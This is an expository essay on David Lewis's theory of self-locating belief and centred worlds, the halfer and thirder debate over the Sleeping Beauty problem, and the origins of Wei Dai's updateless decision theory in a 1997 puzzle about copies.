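# David Lewis on self-locating belief and Sleeping Beauty, and updateless decision theory

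## Belief as self-location: Lewis's theory of 1979

Self-locating belief is belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001), who taught at Princeton, gave the best-known theory of it in 1979. He relied on that theory in a short 2001 paper on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is. Similar puzzles later led Wei Dai, a computer engineer, to updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses a general policy for acting and never has to determine who it is or what time it is. Philosophers take much of their vocabulary for discussing these puzzles from Lewis's 1979 paper.

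A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. A proposition, in Lewis's sense, is a set of possible worlds. The proposition that cats exist is the set of worlds that contain cats, and someone who believes it rules out the worlds without cats. The equations 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 hold in every possible world, so they count as the same proposition, even though a person might know one and not the other. Lewis knew about this problem and set it aside, suggesting that readers who minded could take him to be describing "imaginary hyper-rational creatures".

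Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, and the standard rule for changing credences in the light of evidence is conditioning. If *P* gives your credences now and you learn *E*, your new credence in any proposition *A* should be

$$P_{new}(A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

Conditioning on *E* rules out every world where *E* is false and scales up the credences in the remaining worlds until they add to 1. Suppose you give credence 0.3 to rain and a late bus, 0.1 to rain and a punctual bus, 0.2 to dry weather and a late bus, and 0.4 to dry weather and a punctual bus. Your credence that the bus is late is 0.5. When you see that it is raining, that credence rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Once *E* has credence 1, further conditioning never lowers it, which will be a problem for beliefs about the time.

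### Properties in place of propositions

Most philosophers of the 1970s took beliefs and desires to be attitudes towards propositions. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis agreed that all attitudes should have objects of one kind, because psychology explains action partly through the logical relations among the things people believe and want. But he thought propositions were the wrong kind and proposed properties instead. He took a property to be the set of all possible beings, actual or not, that have it. He argued that properties can serve as the objects of attitudes wherever propositions can, and also in some cases where propositions cannot.

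It is easy to show that the exchange loses nothing. To any set of worlds there corresponds the property of inhabiting some world in that set. Two different propositions can't share such a property: some world belongs to one of them and not the other, and an inhabitant of that world would both have the property and lack it. So the match is one to one. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does, and thereby locates himself in "logical space", the whole range of possible worlds. Lewis admitted that this thesis was not very bold. (Even so, Daniel Nolan has disputed it for selfless desires, and Jason Turner and Neil Feit have defended it.)

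Some properties, however, correspond to no proposition. Being left-handed is one, because some inhabitants of our world are left-handed and others aren't. Lewis calls an attitude about which world is actual *de dicto*, and an attitude about oneself, held as oneself, *de se*. On his theory, all belief is self-location, so belief de dicto is a special case of belief de se. Some beliefs locate the believer within a world as well as among worlds.

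### Four believers

The case for this extra kind of belief rests on examples. John Perry, a philosopher at Stanford, had described an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. Each book narrows down which world he might be in, but he could read forever without learning that he is Lingens or that he is on the sixth floor. He needs to self-ascribe the property of being in aisle five, floor six, which some people in his world have and others lack.

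Lewis agreed that a book could solve Lingens's problem if it said that exactly one person is having the very view Lingens now has, and that this person is Lingens, on floor six. But the book would help only because Lingens already knew, by looking rather than reading, that he himself was having that view, and this knowledge was de se from the start. People nearly always have some such description of themselves available, as Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). An argument based on a person's ignorance of who or where he is therefore needs a stranger example to avoid this complication.

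Lewis's stranger story is about two gods who inhabit a single world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that holds there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because each sees every part of the world equally well and can't tell which viewpoint is his own. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, but his new knowledge would not be knowledge of a proposition, because he already knew every true one.

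Much of Lewis's argument depends on whether the gods' predicament is possible. Haecceitists hold that two worlds can match in every quality and still differ over which individual plays which part. They can say that there is another world, V, exactly like the gods' world W except that the gods have traded places. A god who can't tell which mountain he is on then doesn't know whether his world is W or V, so there is a proposition he doesn't know. Lewis grants that V exists and supposes that the god knows he isn't in it. The god still can't tell which of the two mountains in W he is on. If he is in fact on the tallest mountain, he knows the proposition he would express by "I am on the tallest mountain", since it is true in W. But the same sentence spoken by the other god would express a different proposition, which is false, and he can't tell which god he is.

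This is persuasive only if the god can know that he is in W while still doubting which mountain he is on. A determined haecceitist will deny that he can, and say that knowing one is in W rather than V just is knowing which god one is. This reply commits its defender to haecceities, and Robert Stalnaker, who kept sets of worlds as the objects of belief, conceded in 2008 that his own approach requires them. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, adds that the example at most refutes the identification of propositions with sets of worlds. Someone who distinguishes propositions more finely can say that there are some the gods don't yet know. Lewis would not have minded much, since sets of worlds were his declared target.

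Perry's madman Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume, raises different problems. No possible world contains a Heimson who is Hume, so the proposition that Heimson is Hume is the empty set, which can hardly be what he believes. Ninan observes that this doesn't show much about the de se, because Heimson's wife may also believe that Heimson is Hume, and her belief isn't about herself. Lewis's other problem is deeper. Hume too believed that he was Hume, and he was right. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every respect that bears on belief, so that the two believe the same thing. But they share a world, so any proposition that is true for one is true for the other, and both should be right or both wrong. The difficulty goes away if the object of belief is a property, because both men self-ascribe the property of being Hume and only Hume has it.

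Lewis assumes here that what a person believes depends only on the state of their head. Many philosophers reject this assumption, and they can say that Hume and Heimson believe different things. Ninan therefore builds his own case for the de se on another of Perry's examples. A bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers agree that the bear is attacking him and will maul him unless he curls up, and both want him to escape. He curls up and his friend does not. But if people who agree believe the same propositions, and people with the same beliefs and desires act alike, other things being equal, then the hikers should act alike.

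Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who deny that self-locating attitudes play a special part in explaining action, answer that other things are not equal, because only the victim can bring it about that the victim curls up. Ninan replies that either hiker can curl up, and the friend still doesn't. The hiker argument is probably the best one for a distinct class of self-locating beliefs, since it needs neither omniscient gods nor a disputed theory of the mind. It supports Perry's theory and Lewis's equally well.

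Lewis uses the example of an insomniac to show that self-locating ignorance can be about time. The man lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978 and doesn't keep track of the hour. He knows what sort of world he lives in and where his whole life sits in space and time, including the fact that he spends that night awake and wondering what time it is. Considered as a person who lasts from birth to death, he has no relevant property left to self-ascribe, yet he doesn't know the time. Lewis concludes that the believer here must be a time-slice, a more or less momentary stage of the man. The slice at 3:49 a.m. fails to self-ascribe the property of being at 3:49 a.m. This example is more relevant to Sleeping Beauty than the one about the gods, because she knows who she is and is unsure only of the day.

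### Centred worlds

W. V. Quine had come close to the same idea with the example of a cat who wants to get onto a roof to escape a dog. His desire is hard to describe as a desire for a class of worlds, because some worlds contain two such cats, one on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws, and it is unclear whether he wants or fears such a world. Quine suggested marking a point of space and time in each world. The cat then wants the worlds whose mark falls on a cat safely on a roof, and fears those whose mark falls on a cat in a dog's jaws. A world with both cats can belong to either class, depending on where the mark falls.

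Lewis saw that classes of these centred worlds correspond to properties. A property corresponds to the class of centred worlds whose marked individual has it, and a class of centred worlds corresponds to the property of being an individual so marked. He also suggested marking an inhabitant instead of a point, in case two cats could occupy the same place at once. Philosophers now usually treat a centred world as a possible world together with a marked individual at a time within it. In *What Are Centered Worlds?*, Liao (2012) borrows an image from Lewis and compares a possible world to a map, and a centred world to a map with a "you are here" arrow.

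The definition runs into trouble with time travel. Liao imagines a shopper whose older self travels back to the same moment and stands elsewhere in the shop. The two are the same person at the same time, but only the younger one is spilling sugar. Liao thinks Lewis actually did not define centres in terms of anything else. Where nobody travels in time, world, person and time are enough. A reader also does not have to accept Lewis's notorious belief that other worlds are as real and concrete as ours. Lewis himself said that most analyses work equally well if worlds are abstract.

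### Wanting to be someone, somewhere

Lewis extends the theory to desire. People mostly want to have properties, such as being healthy or visiting Swindon. These desires alone would not prove much, because each might come with an equivalent desire about worlds. Lewis therefore returns to the two gods, who look over their world, like what they see, and want to inhabit exactly that world. Their desires about propositions are already as specific as possible, but neither much cares which god he is. If one began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he does now without wanting any further proposition.

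Lewis gives a more everyday example from his own life. He is dealing with graduate admissions, and he knows he will have finished by next Wednesday evening. Then he will sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over", a line he takes from the philosopher Arthur Prior. He will be pleased that the chore is behind him in time, not that he lives in a world where it ends on that Wednesday, because he already knows that about the world today and is still unhappy.

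Lewis holds that wants of this kind are not equivalent to any want about worlds. Lingens, for example, wants to get out of the library. There could be a world where two lost readers both fit everything he knows about himself, and only one gets out. Lingens neither likes nor dislikes that world as such; he wants to be the reader who gets out. If Lewis is right, even a complete ranking of whole worlds leaves out part of what people want.

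### Perry's two objects, and the trouble with self-ascription

Perry drew a different theory from the same cases. As Lewis retells it, each belief has two objects. One is a pair of an individual and a property, and the belief is true if the individual has the property. The other is a function that takes any believer and returns such a pair. Hume and Heimson share the function, which explains how their heads are alike. Their pairs differ because one contains Hume and the other contains Heimson, which is why only Hume is right. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist, the psychiatrist comes to share Heimson's pair, which captures a plain sense in which they now agree.

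Lewis was sure that this works as well as his own theory, but doubted that the extra complexity had any benefit. He explains beliefs about other people by self-ascription and facts outside the believer's head. To believe of a stranger that he is a spy, one must be acquainted with him in some way, such as by watching him, and self-ascribe the property of watching a spy. The account handles well David Kaplan's example of a man who watches himself in reflecting glass, doesn't recognise himself, and thinks that the person he is watching has burning trousers. The man has a belief about himself, but he hasn't yet self-ascribed the property of having burning trousers.

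Agreement between people is harder for Lewis's theory to explain. In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) start from the point that two people can believe the same property without agreeing, since Hume and Heimson do so and one of them is wrong. They then argue that if the objects of belief are properties, in many cases one person cannot know of any content that believing it would amount to agreeing with another. Some beliefs would then be impossible to pass on, which seems false, since people tell each other that they are ill and are understood. Caie and Ninan keep propositions as the objects of belief, and treat self-ascription as a further relation, settled by a person's propositional beliefs together with other facts. The problem of agreement looks serious for Lewis if one wants a theory of communication. It matters less for the credences of one person reasoning alone, which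 is what Lewis used the theory for in 2001.

Another complaint is about self-ascription itself. Holton (2005) noted that Lewis makes it the primitive relation, so that nothing de se has to appear in the content of the belief. Holton and, separately, Cappelen and Dever later objected that the theory depends heavily on this relation and that Lewis hardly explains it. An explanation would have to distinguish self-ascribing a property from ascribing it to someone who happens to be oneself. Wüstholz (2017), in *De Se Beliefs, Self-Ascription, and Primitiveness*, reviewed the usual explanations, found the most common ones circular, question-begging or epistemically problematic, and concluded that one can only take the notion as primitive.

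Jackson and Stoljar, in *Understanding self-ascription*, defend Lewis by separating his proposal about belief de se from his proposal about beliefs concerning particular things. They think that the worries come from the second proposal and that the first is central to his theory. Another reply is that anyone who models belief by possible worlds starts from an unexplained notion, that of a world's being compatible with what a person believes, and Lewis applies the same notion to centred worlds. His theory therefore doesn't analyse what it is to think of oneself as oneself, but other possible-worlds theories of belief also leave this basic notion unexplained.

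### "Very little"

Lewis expected common-sense psychology, once made systematic, to look a lot like Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent's probabilities and utilities together govern what the agent does. He wrote that "very little" happens to this theory if all attitudes are de se. Centred worlds replace worlds, and each centred world gets a probability and a utility. An agent's credence in a property is the total probability of the centred worlds where the property holds, and the property's desirability comes from adding up the utilities of those centred worlds, weighted by probability. Lewis illustrated this with a choice that Lingens faces when he might be in either of two libraries.

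Lewis's theory seems right as a description of an agent at one moment, but standard rules for updating credences cannot handle some changes in self-locating belief over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Egan and Titelbaum give the example of a professor who at 11:30 is certain that it is not yet noon. At noon he ought to be certain of the opposite, but conditioning can neither lower a credence of 1 nor raise a credence of 0. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, "probability kinematics", which covers evidence that falls short of certainty, fails here too.

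Papers on Sleeping Beauty often quote the "very little" remark to show that Lewis took conditioning to be the correct rule for self-locating belief. Schwarz, in *Lewis on updating and self-location*, thinks this too quick. The failure of conditioning in such cases is rather obvious, and Lewis was not likely to miss it. Besides, he was writing about decision theory, and it isn't clear that rules for revising belief are an essential part of that. (Schwarz concedes that Lewis does mention, among the things that stay the same, that probabilities change under the impact of perception.)

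Lewis did give a Dutch book argument for conditioning, in *Why Conditionalize*. Such an argument describes bets that a person would accept singly but that together guarantee a loss. Lewis explained that the bets matter because someone open to them holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not because a cunning bookmaker might turn up. Yet Schwarz finds him sceptical, in the preface to that piece and elsewhere, that conditioning is the only proper rule, and not only because of self-location.

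The most telling evidence is a footnote that Lewis published in 1996. In it, he sees that it is minutes before midnight and turns out the light. Over "a long and sleepless night" his credence shifts from its being before midnight to its being after. Lewis calls it "far from obvious" that this revision follows Jeffrey's rule, let alone conditioning, so he clearly knew of the problem by 1996. Schwarz allows that none of this settles what Lewis thought in 1979, but he finds little evidence that Lewis ever believed in conditioning alone. The 1979 theory explains what the insomniac's credences are about, but not how they should change during the night.

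## Lewis's argument that Sleeping Beauty should say one half

On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty what they are going to do and then put her to sleep. On Monday they wake her briefly, give her a drug that erases her memory of this waking, and let her fall asleep again. They also toss a fair coin, and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. She can't tell a Tuesday waking from a Monday one. When she wakes up, what should her credence be that the coin lands heads?

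In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) argued for 1/3. He took the name of the puzzle from Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Lewis defended 1/2 the next year in *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga*.

When Beauty wakes, she might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world and differ only in the day, so each situation is a set of centred worlds in the sense of Lewis's 1979 theory.

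### Two derivations from shared premises

Elga and Lewis agree on most of the steps. Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2, because she knows the coin is fair. On waking, she should give T1 and T2 equal credence, since the same propositions are true in both and the two feel exactly alike. It does not matter whether the researchers toss the coin before first waking her or on Monday night. If they tell her during the Monday waking that it is Monday, she should condition on the news, which rules out T2.

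These premises tie together her credence in heads on waking and her credence after the Monday news. Call the first one *x*. H1 then has credence *x*, and T1 and T2 have (1 − *x*)/2 each. After she rules out T2, her credence in heads is

$$\frac{x}{x+\frac{1-x}{2}}=\frac{2x}{1+x}$$

This comes to 1/2 if *x* is 1/3, and to 2/3 if *x* is 1/2. Beauty therefore can't say 1/2 both times, and the two philosophers disagree about when she should say it.

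Elga starts from Beauty's credence after she learns that it is Monday. Suppose the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence in H1 is then her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which should be 1/2. So H1 and T1 were equally likely before she learned the day. T1 and T2 were also equally likely then, so each of the three had a credence of 1/3.

Lewis assumes that "Only new relevant evidence, centred or uncentred, produces a change in credence", and that Beauty's evidence on waking, that she is in H1, T1 or T2, is not relevant to heads versus tails. She knew all along that she would wake up, so he concludes that her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and that T1 and T2 get 1/4 each.

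| | Thirder | Lewisian halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 1/2 after the Monday news | 1/2 on waking |
| H1, T1, T2 on waking | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Heads after the Monday news | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Elga grants that Beauty learns nothing on waking that rules out a possible world. He thinks her credence in heads should fall anyway, because the day has become relevant to it. She is now unsure whether it is Monday, when heads would have credence 1/2, or Tuesday, when it would have credence 0. He therefore disputes Lewis's remark that very little happens to decision theory when centred worlds replace worlds, and says the change raises at least one new question about how to update. He also accepts that his answer violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that if you are certain you will have a given credence tomorrow, and you expect neither new information nor any mental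 mishap in between, you should have that credence today.

### Evidence from the future

Lewis has to explain why anyone should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads when nobody has tossed it yet. The Principal Principle, which he himself formulated in 1980, seems to forbid this. The principle is that someone who knows the chance of an outcome should adopt that chance as their credence, unless they have "inadmissible" evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the outcome other than through its chance.

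Lewis appeals to the proviso about inadmissible evidence. He thinks that if a prophet's record were so good that we had to take seriously the idea that he gets news from the future, we should follow his advice even when he recommends a credence that differs from the known chance. "It is Monday" is supposed to be inadmissible for a similar reason, because Beauty learns from it that she isn't in the future yet, which is information about the future.

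This would be easier to accept if the news were evidence about the coin for other people too. A researcher at the bedside also knows that it is Monday, and nobody thinks he should be 2/3 confident of heads. Lewis can answer that the researcher never seriously considered that it might be Tuesday, so the news rules out nothing for him. But then the difference comes from the credences Beauty woke up with, which the thirder disputes. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, thinks arguing about admissibility is the wrong approach because philosophers don't agree on what makes evidence admissible.

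Lewis's answer also conflicts with Reflection. As Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, points out, Beauty knows on Sunday that she will move to 2/3 on Monday after the news, however the coin lands, and yet she stays at 1/2. He considers this arguably worse than the thirder's violation, because Beauty knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3. (It also exposes her to a pair of bets that lose money for certain.)

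### Many wakings

The costs of both answers grow with the number of wakings. Suppose that tails means *N* wakings on successive days, with the same memory loss after each, and heads still means one. A Lewisian halfer gives heads 1/2 on waking and divides the other half equally among the *N* tails wakings, so each gets 1/(2*N*). If Beauty then learns that this is the first waking, her credence in heads becomes

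$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/(2N)}=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

With a million wakings, this is about 0.999999. She is practically certain that a fair coin will land heads, though nobody has tossed it.

A thirder considers *N* + 1 possible wakings equally likely, and *N* of them happen only if the coin lands tails. Her credence in tails on waking is therefore also *N*/(*N* + 1). On Sunday she thought heads and tails equally likely, and since then she has experienced only what she knew she would. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence returns to 1/2, which seems right, but until then she is practically certain of tails merely because tails would have meant more wakings.

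Meacham turns both results into sceptical arguments. Against the thirder, he supposes you have a small credence that scientists are constantly making brains in vats whose experiences match yours exactly. Each new brain is another thing you might be, so your credence in this hypothesis keeps rising towards 1. If it began at 1/100, it would reach 1/2 after 98 brains.

His argument against Lewis uses an enemy who threatens to create a large number of such brains at midnight and destroy them an hour later. On Lewis's view, your credence that she carries out the threat does not change when the brains appear, but falls as they disappear. If you were 99 per cent sure that she would create and destroy 9,899 brains, by morning you should be about 1 per cent confident that she did. Meacham thinks that the thirder has the worse problem, because almost everyone gives some credence to worlds where copies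 of them multiply, whereas Lewis's answer causes problems only for people in bizarre circumstances.

In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr defends 1/3 with a qualification that avoids part of the difficulty. He thinks 1/3 is exactly right only when the expected total amount of conscious, rational life in the universe doesn't depend on the coin. If Beauty knew that she was the only rational being and that tails would double her conscious life, he thinks she should say 1/2. In an ordinary populated world the correction is negligible, so she would still be nearly certain of tails in the case with a million wakings.

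### Forgetting what day it is

Lewis's premise that only new evidence changes credence is false as it stands, because forgetting can change it too. Monton (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, describes a man who wakes in a windowless room, sees from his clock that it is 11 a.m., and is confident that it is light outside. Then he drops the clock and forgets whether it read 11 a.m. or 11 p.m. His credence that it is light should fall, though he has learned nothing that would lower it. Monton thinks something similar happens to Beauty, who knows what day it is on Sunday but not on Monday. If she knew it was Monday, she would give heads a credence of 1/2, and if she knew it was Tuesday, she would give it 0, so losing track of the day should lower her credence below 1/2.

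Lewis would need to amend his premise to cover relevant evidence lost as well as gained, but it doesn't follow that Beauty has lost any. Monton assumes that she would say 1/2 if she knew it was Monday, but Lewis denies this for the case where she has just found out. On his figures, she is 3/4 confident that it is Monday, and her credence in heads is 2/3 given Monday and 0 given Tuesday. Her overall credence in heads is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, rejects the diagnosis for another reason. He thinks the difficulty comes from the possible memory loss on Monday night, which gives Beauty's Sunday state two successors, rather than from a failure to keep track of the day.

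### Saying one half twice

A double halfer thinks Beauty should say 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday. This is possible only if she doesn't condition on the news in the ordinary way. Meacham proposes a rule he calls compartmentalized conditionalization. Beauty first settles her credences in possible worlds, lowering one to zero only if her evidence rules out that world. Then she divides each world's credence among the places and times in it where she might be. Learning that it is Monday rules out Tuesday in the tails world but not the world itself, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. It also stays there if tails leads to a million wakings, and the brains in vats make no difference.

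The post *sleeping beauty should remain pure* objects to this stability in a similar model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If Beauty wakes a million times on tails, the news rules out 99.9999 per cent of the situations she could have been in if the coin landed tails, yet her credence in tails doesn't change. Bostrom replies that she occupies a different position in time before and after the news, so her later credences need not result from conditioning her earlier ones on it.

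A more serious objection is that details with no connection to the coin change the double halfer's answer. Dorr gives Beauty's room a skylight. The weather on each day is in one of *n* equally likely states, and it is independent of the coin and of the weather on the other day. When Beauty sees rain, she learns a proposition about the world: that she wakes at least once while it is raining. This has probability 1/*n* given heads. Given tails she has two chances, so the probability is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)². Conditioning on the proposition gives a credence in heads of

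$$\frac{n}{3n-1}$$

With one kind of weather this is 1/2, with ten it is about 0.34, and with very many it approaches 1/3. Real wakings vary in countless ways, such as traffic noise, shadows on the ceiling or how hungry one is, so a halfer who reasons like this ends up close to 1/3 in any realistic version of the experiment. Dorr adds that if Beauty wakes with her eyes shut, she says 1/2 while knowing that she will lower her credence whatever she sees when she opens them, and it seems absurd that she should have to look first.

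The challenge defeats some halfers but not Lewis. He would have Beauty condition on the centred evidence that it is raining now. Before she looks, she gives credence 1/(2*n*) to H1 with rain today, and 1/(4*n*) to each of T1 and T2 with rain today. These are in the same proportion as her credences in H1, T1 and T2 themselves, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she sees rain. Meacham makes the same point with black and white rooms. On tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday, and on heads a second coin toss decides the colour. When she sees a black room, Lewis's and Elga's answers don't change, but Meacham's own drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

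Conitzer has a case that is even worse for the double halfer. Beauty wakes on both days, sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday, and can't tell the coins apart. Suppose she sees heads. She can rule out only the world where both coins landed tails, and the coins match in just one of the remaining three. Meacham's rule therefore gives 1/3 for a match, and it does the same if she sees tails. But the result she sees has no bearing on whether two fair coins match, so the correct answer is 1/2. She gets that answer if she treats her present waking as a random one from her actual world, as a Lewisian would. Conitzer notes that this method also has a problem, which John Pittard discovered. Two participants in an experiment who share all their information can end up with different credences.

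In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) aim to refute every kind of halfer. They add a second coin, which decides whether Beauty's single waking on heads falls on Monday or Tuesday. A halfer still says 1/2 for heads on waking. But they argue, by conditioning her Sunday credences on her being awake on the day in question, that Beauty should say 1/3 whether she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday. They conclude that she should say 1/3 without learning which day it is.

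A Lewisian can reject that step. On waking he gives 1/4 each to heads on Monday, heads on Tuesday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. Learning that it is Monday rules out the two Tuesday possibilities, and his credence in heads stays at 1/2. He is consistent, but only because he treats the day as evidence about the coin, as he did to reach 2/3 in the original problem.

### Planning to be accurate

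Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, gives a new defence of Lewis's figures that doesn't rely on Lewis's premise about evidence. He asks what credences Beauty should plan on Sunday to wake up with if she wants to maximise their expected accuracy. A measure *V* scores credences by how close they are to the truth. Schwarz assumes that *V* is "strictly proper", meaning that anyone who holds a set of probabilities expects that set to score better than any other.

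If Beauty considered only Monday morning, she would plan to wake up certain that it was Monday, with heads at 1/2. But if the coin lands tails, the memory loss puts her back in the same state on Tuesday, when she would be certain of something false. Schwarz therefore counts both tails wakings as successors of her Sunday state and averages their scores. The expected accuracy of waking with credences *P* is then

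$$\tfrac12 V(P,H_1)+\tfrac14 V(P,T_1)+\tfrac14 V(P,T_2)$$

Because *V* is strictly proper, the best *P* matches these weights, which are Lewis's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The same method gives 2/3 for heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday. If she added the two tails scores instead of averaging them, all three weights would be equal and her initial credence in heads would be 1/3.

So the argument depends on averaging scores rather than adding them. Schwarz supports averaging by considering people who may split in two. Suppose you are undecided between a theory on which people constantly split, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and one on which they don't. If you added scores, you would grow ever more confident in the splitting theory without any relevant evidence. If scores are positive, adding also implies that it would be better to split into many people with poor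 beliefs than to remain one person with good ones.

Schwarz concedes to the thirders that Beauty's evidence on Monday supports heads only to degree 1/3. The set-up alone equally supports the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday. According to evidentialism, rational people always match their beliefs to their present evidence. If that were true, 1/3 would be correct. Schwarz rejects evidentialism because he thinks earlier beliefs also constrain later ones, and he suspects that this is what halfers and thirders really disagree about. In another paper, *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), he argues that evidentialism conflicts with convincing norms about how beliefs should change over time.

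At a talk by Schwarz, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran asked how confident Beauty should be of heads on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz writes that the intuitive answer is 1/2, but that treating the tails wakings as two separate successors seems to yield 2/3, because the Monday one has no successor of its own. He thinks the comparison with splitting fails here. He can recover 1/2 on one theory of rational choice, but can offer only an analogy on its main rival.

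### Beauty dreams

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that Lewis's original position is inconsistent. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, before the researchers wake her or leave her asleep. She dreams however the coin lands, so dreaming is no evidence about it, and her credence in heads is still 1/2. But she can't tell which day it is, so part of that 1/2 must go to heads on Tuesday (H2), and H1 gets less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out H2. If her credence in H1 during the dream was *h*, her credence in heads is now

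$$\frac{h}{h+1/2}$$

This is below 1/2 whenever *h* is below 1/2. If, while dreaming, she also thought the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, then *h* was 1/4 and the result is 1/3. The argument uses only conditioning and the principle that irrelevant evidence does not change credences, both of which Lewis accepted.

Dorr had made a similar argument in 2002. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but if it lands heads she gets a weaker drug, and her memories return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. When they don't return, she rules out heads and Tuesday (H2) and arrives at 1/3. Halfers objected that this version adds a waking to the original. Ackermans's version doesn't, and nothing in the original story prevents Beauty from dreaming.

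A Lewisian can still say that a Beauty who dreams is in a different position from one who doesn't. Ackermans replies that Beauty's memory of the dream contains no evidence about the coin. If evidentialism is true, the same relevant evidence always permits the same credences, so dreaming can't matter. The halfer's best answer must therefore give up evidentialism, as Schwarz already has. But Ackermans also asks him why Beauty shouldn't adopt the credences she would have after a dream without dreaming, if she can work out what they would be and they look ideally rational.

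Ackermans also finds a fault in Schwarz's method. Schwarz has the researchers erase Beauty's memory only if the coin lands tails, but in Lewis's version they erase it on Monday however the coin lands. After heads, Beauty then wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, and this waking counts as another successor of her Sunday state. Averaging over it halves the weight of H1, so the method gives heads a probability of 1/3. In a case with a million wakings on tails, where Beauty learns the date at once on all but the first two, the method makes her 0.999998 confident of heads when she wakes and doesn't learn the date.

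Ackermans repairs the method by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores 1/2 and 2/3 in all these versions. The repaired method still gives 1/3 if she dreams, so a Lewisian can use it to defend treating the two cases differently. Ackermans considers this the most plausible defence of Lewis but doubts that it is stable, because if Beauty cares about accuracy, she should also care on Sunday about her credences after the Monday news. When Ackermans gives those credences equal weight and scores accuracy by squared error, the best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. Schwarz had considered judging a plan by all the beliefs that follow from it, but was wary because of cases where heads means that a person will die soon after waking and tails means that she will live a long life. Averaging over her whole future would then favour waking up confident of heads.

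## From self-location to policies: how Wei Dai reached updateless decision theory

Near the end of his 1979 paper, Lewis gives Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, a decision to make. Lingens knows he is either on the sixth floor of Stanford's Main Library, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of Widener, at Harvard, where the way out is up. He has learned from the books that an amnesiac is lost in each building, and he has worked out that he is one of the two. Lewis numbers eight cases and calls a case good if Lingens gets out.

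| What the two amnesiacs do | Lingens is the one at Stanford | Lingens is the one at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | 1: good | 3: bad |
| Stanford up, Widener down | 2: bad | 4: bad |
| Stanford down, Widener up | 5: good | 7: good |
| Both go up | 6: bad | 8: good |

If Lingens goes down, he brings about case 1, 3, 4 or 5. If he goes up, he brings about 2, 6, 7 or 8. Each row of the table is one sort of world. Stalnaker had argued that a theory of rational action should treat sets of worlds as the objects of belief and desire, because an agent chooses between ways the world might go. Lewis replies that cases 1 and 3 are in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, and that Lingens has to distinguish them because he escapes in only one.

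If *p* is Lingens's credence that he is at Stanford, going down frees him with probability *p* and going up frees him with probability 1 − *p*. The other man's choice does not affect these probabilities. Lewis still lets the other man act independently, so whichever way Lingens goes, the other may go up or down. He does not ask whether two men who reason alike from the same evidence could choose differently, a question that matters a great deal in Dai's decision theory.

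### A puzzle about copies

Dai came to the subject through a puzzle of his own, which he posted in September 1997 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. A volunteer takes a sleeping pill and the experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the volunteer and wakes both in identical rooms. If it lands tails, he wakes only the original. Dai asked how probable it is, for someone waking up, that he is a clone, how probable heads is, and how probable heads is once he learns that he is not a clone. The puzzle is Sleeping Beauty with a second person in place of a second day, and with heads and tails swapped.

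Dai saw two possible sets of answers: 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3, or 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, chose the first set, arguing that the volunteer has received no additional information about what happened, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Four years later, Lewis used much the same argument and got the same numbers.

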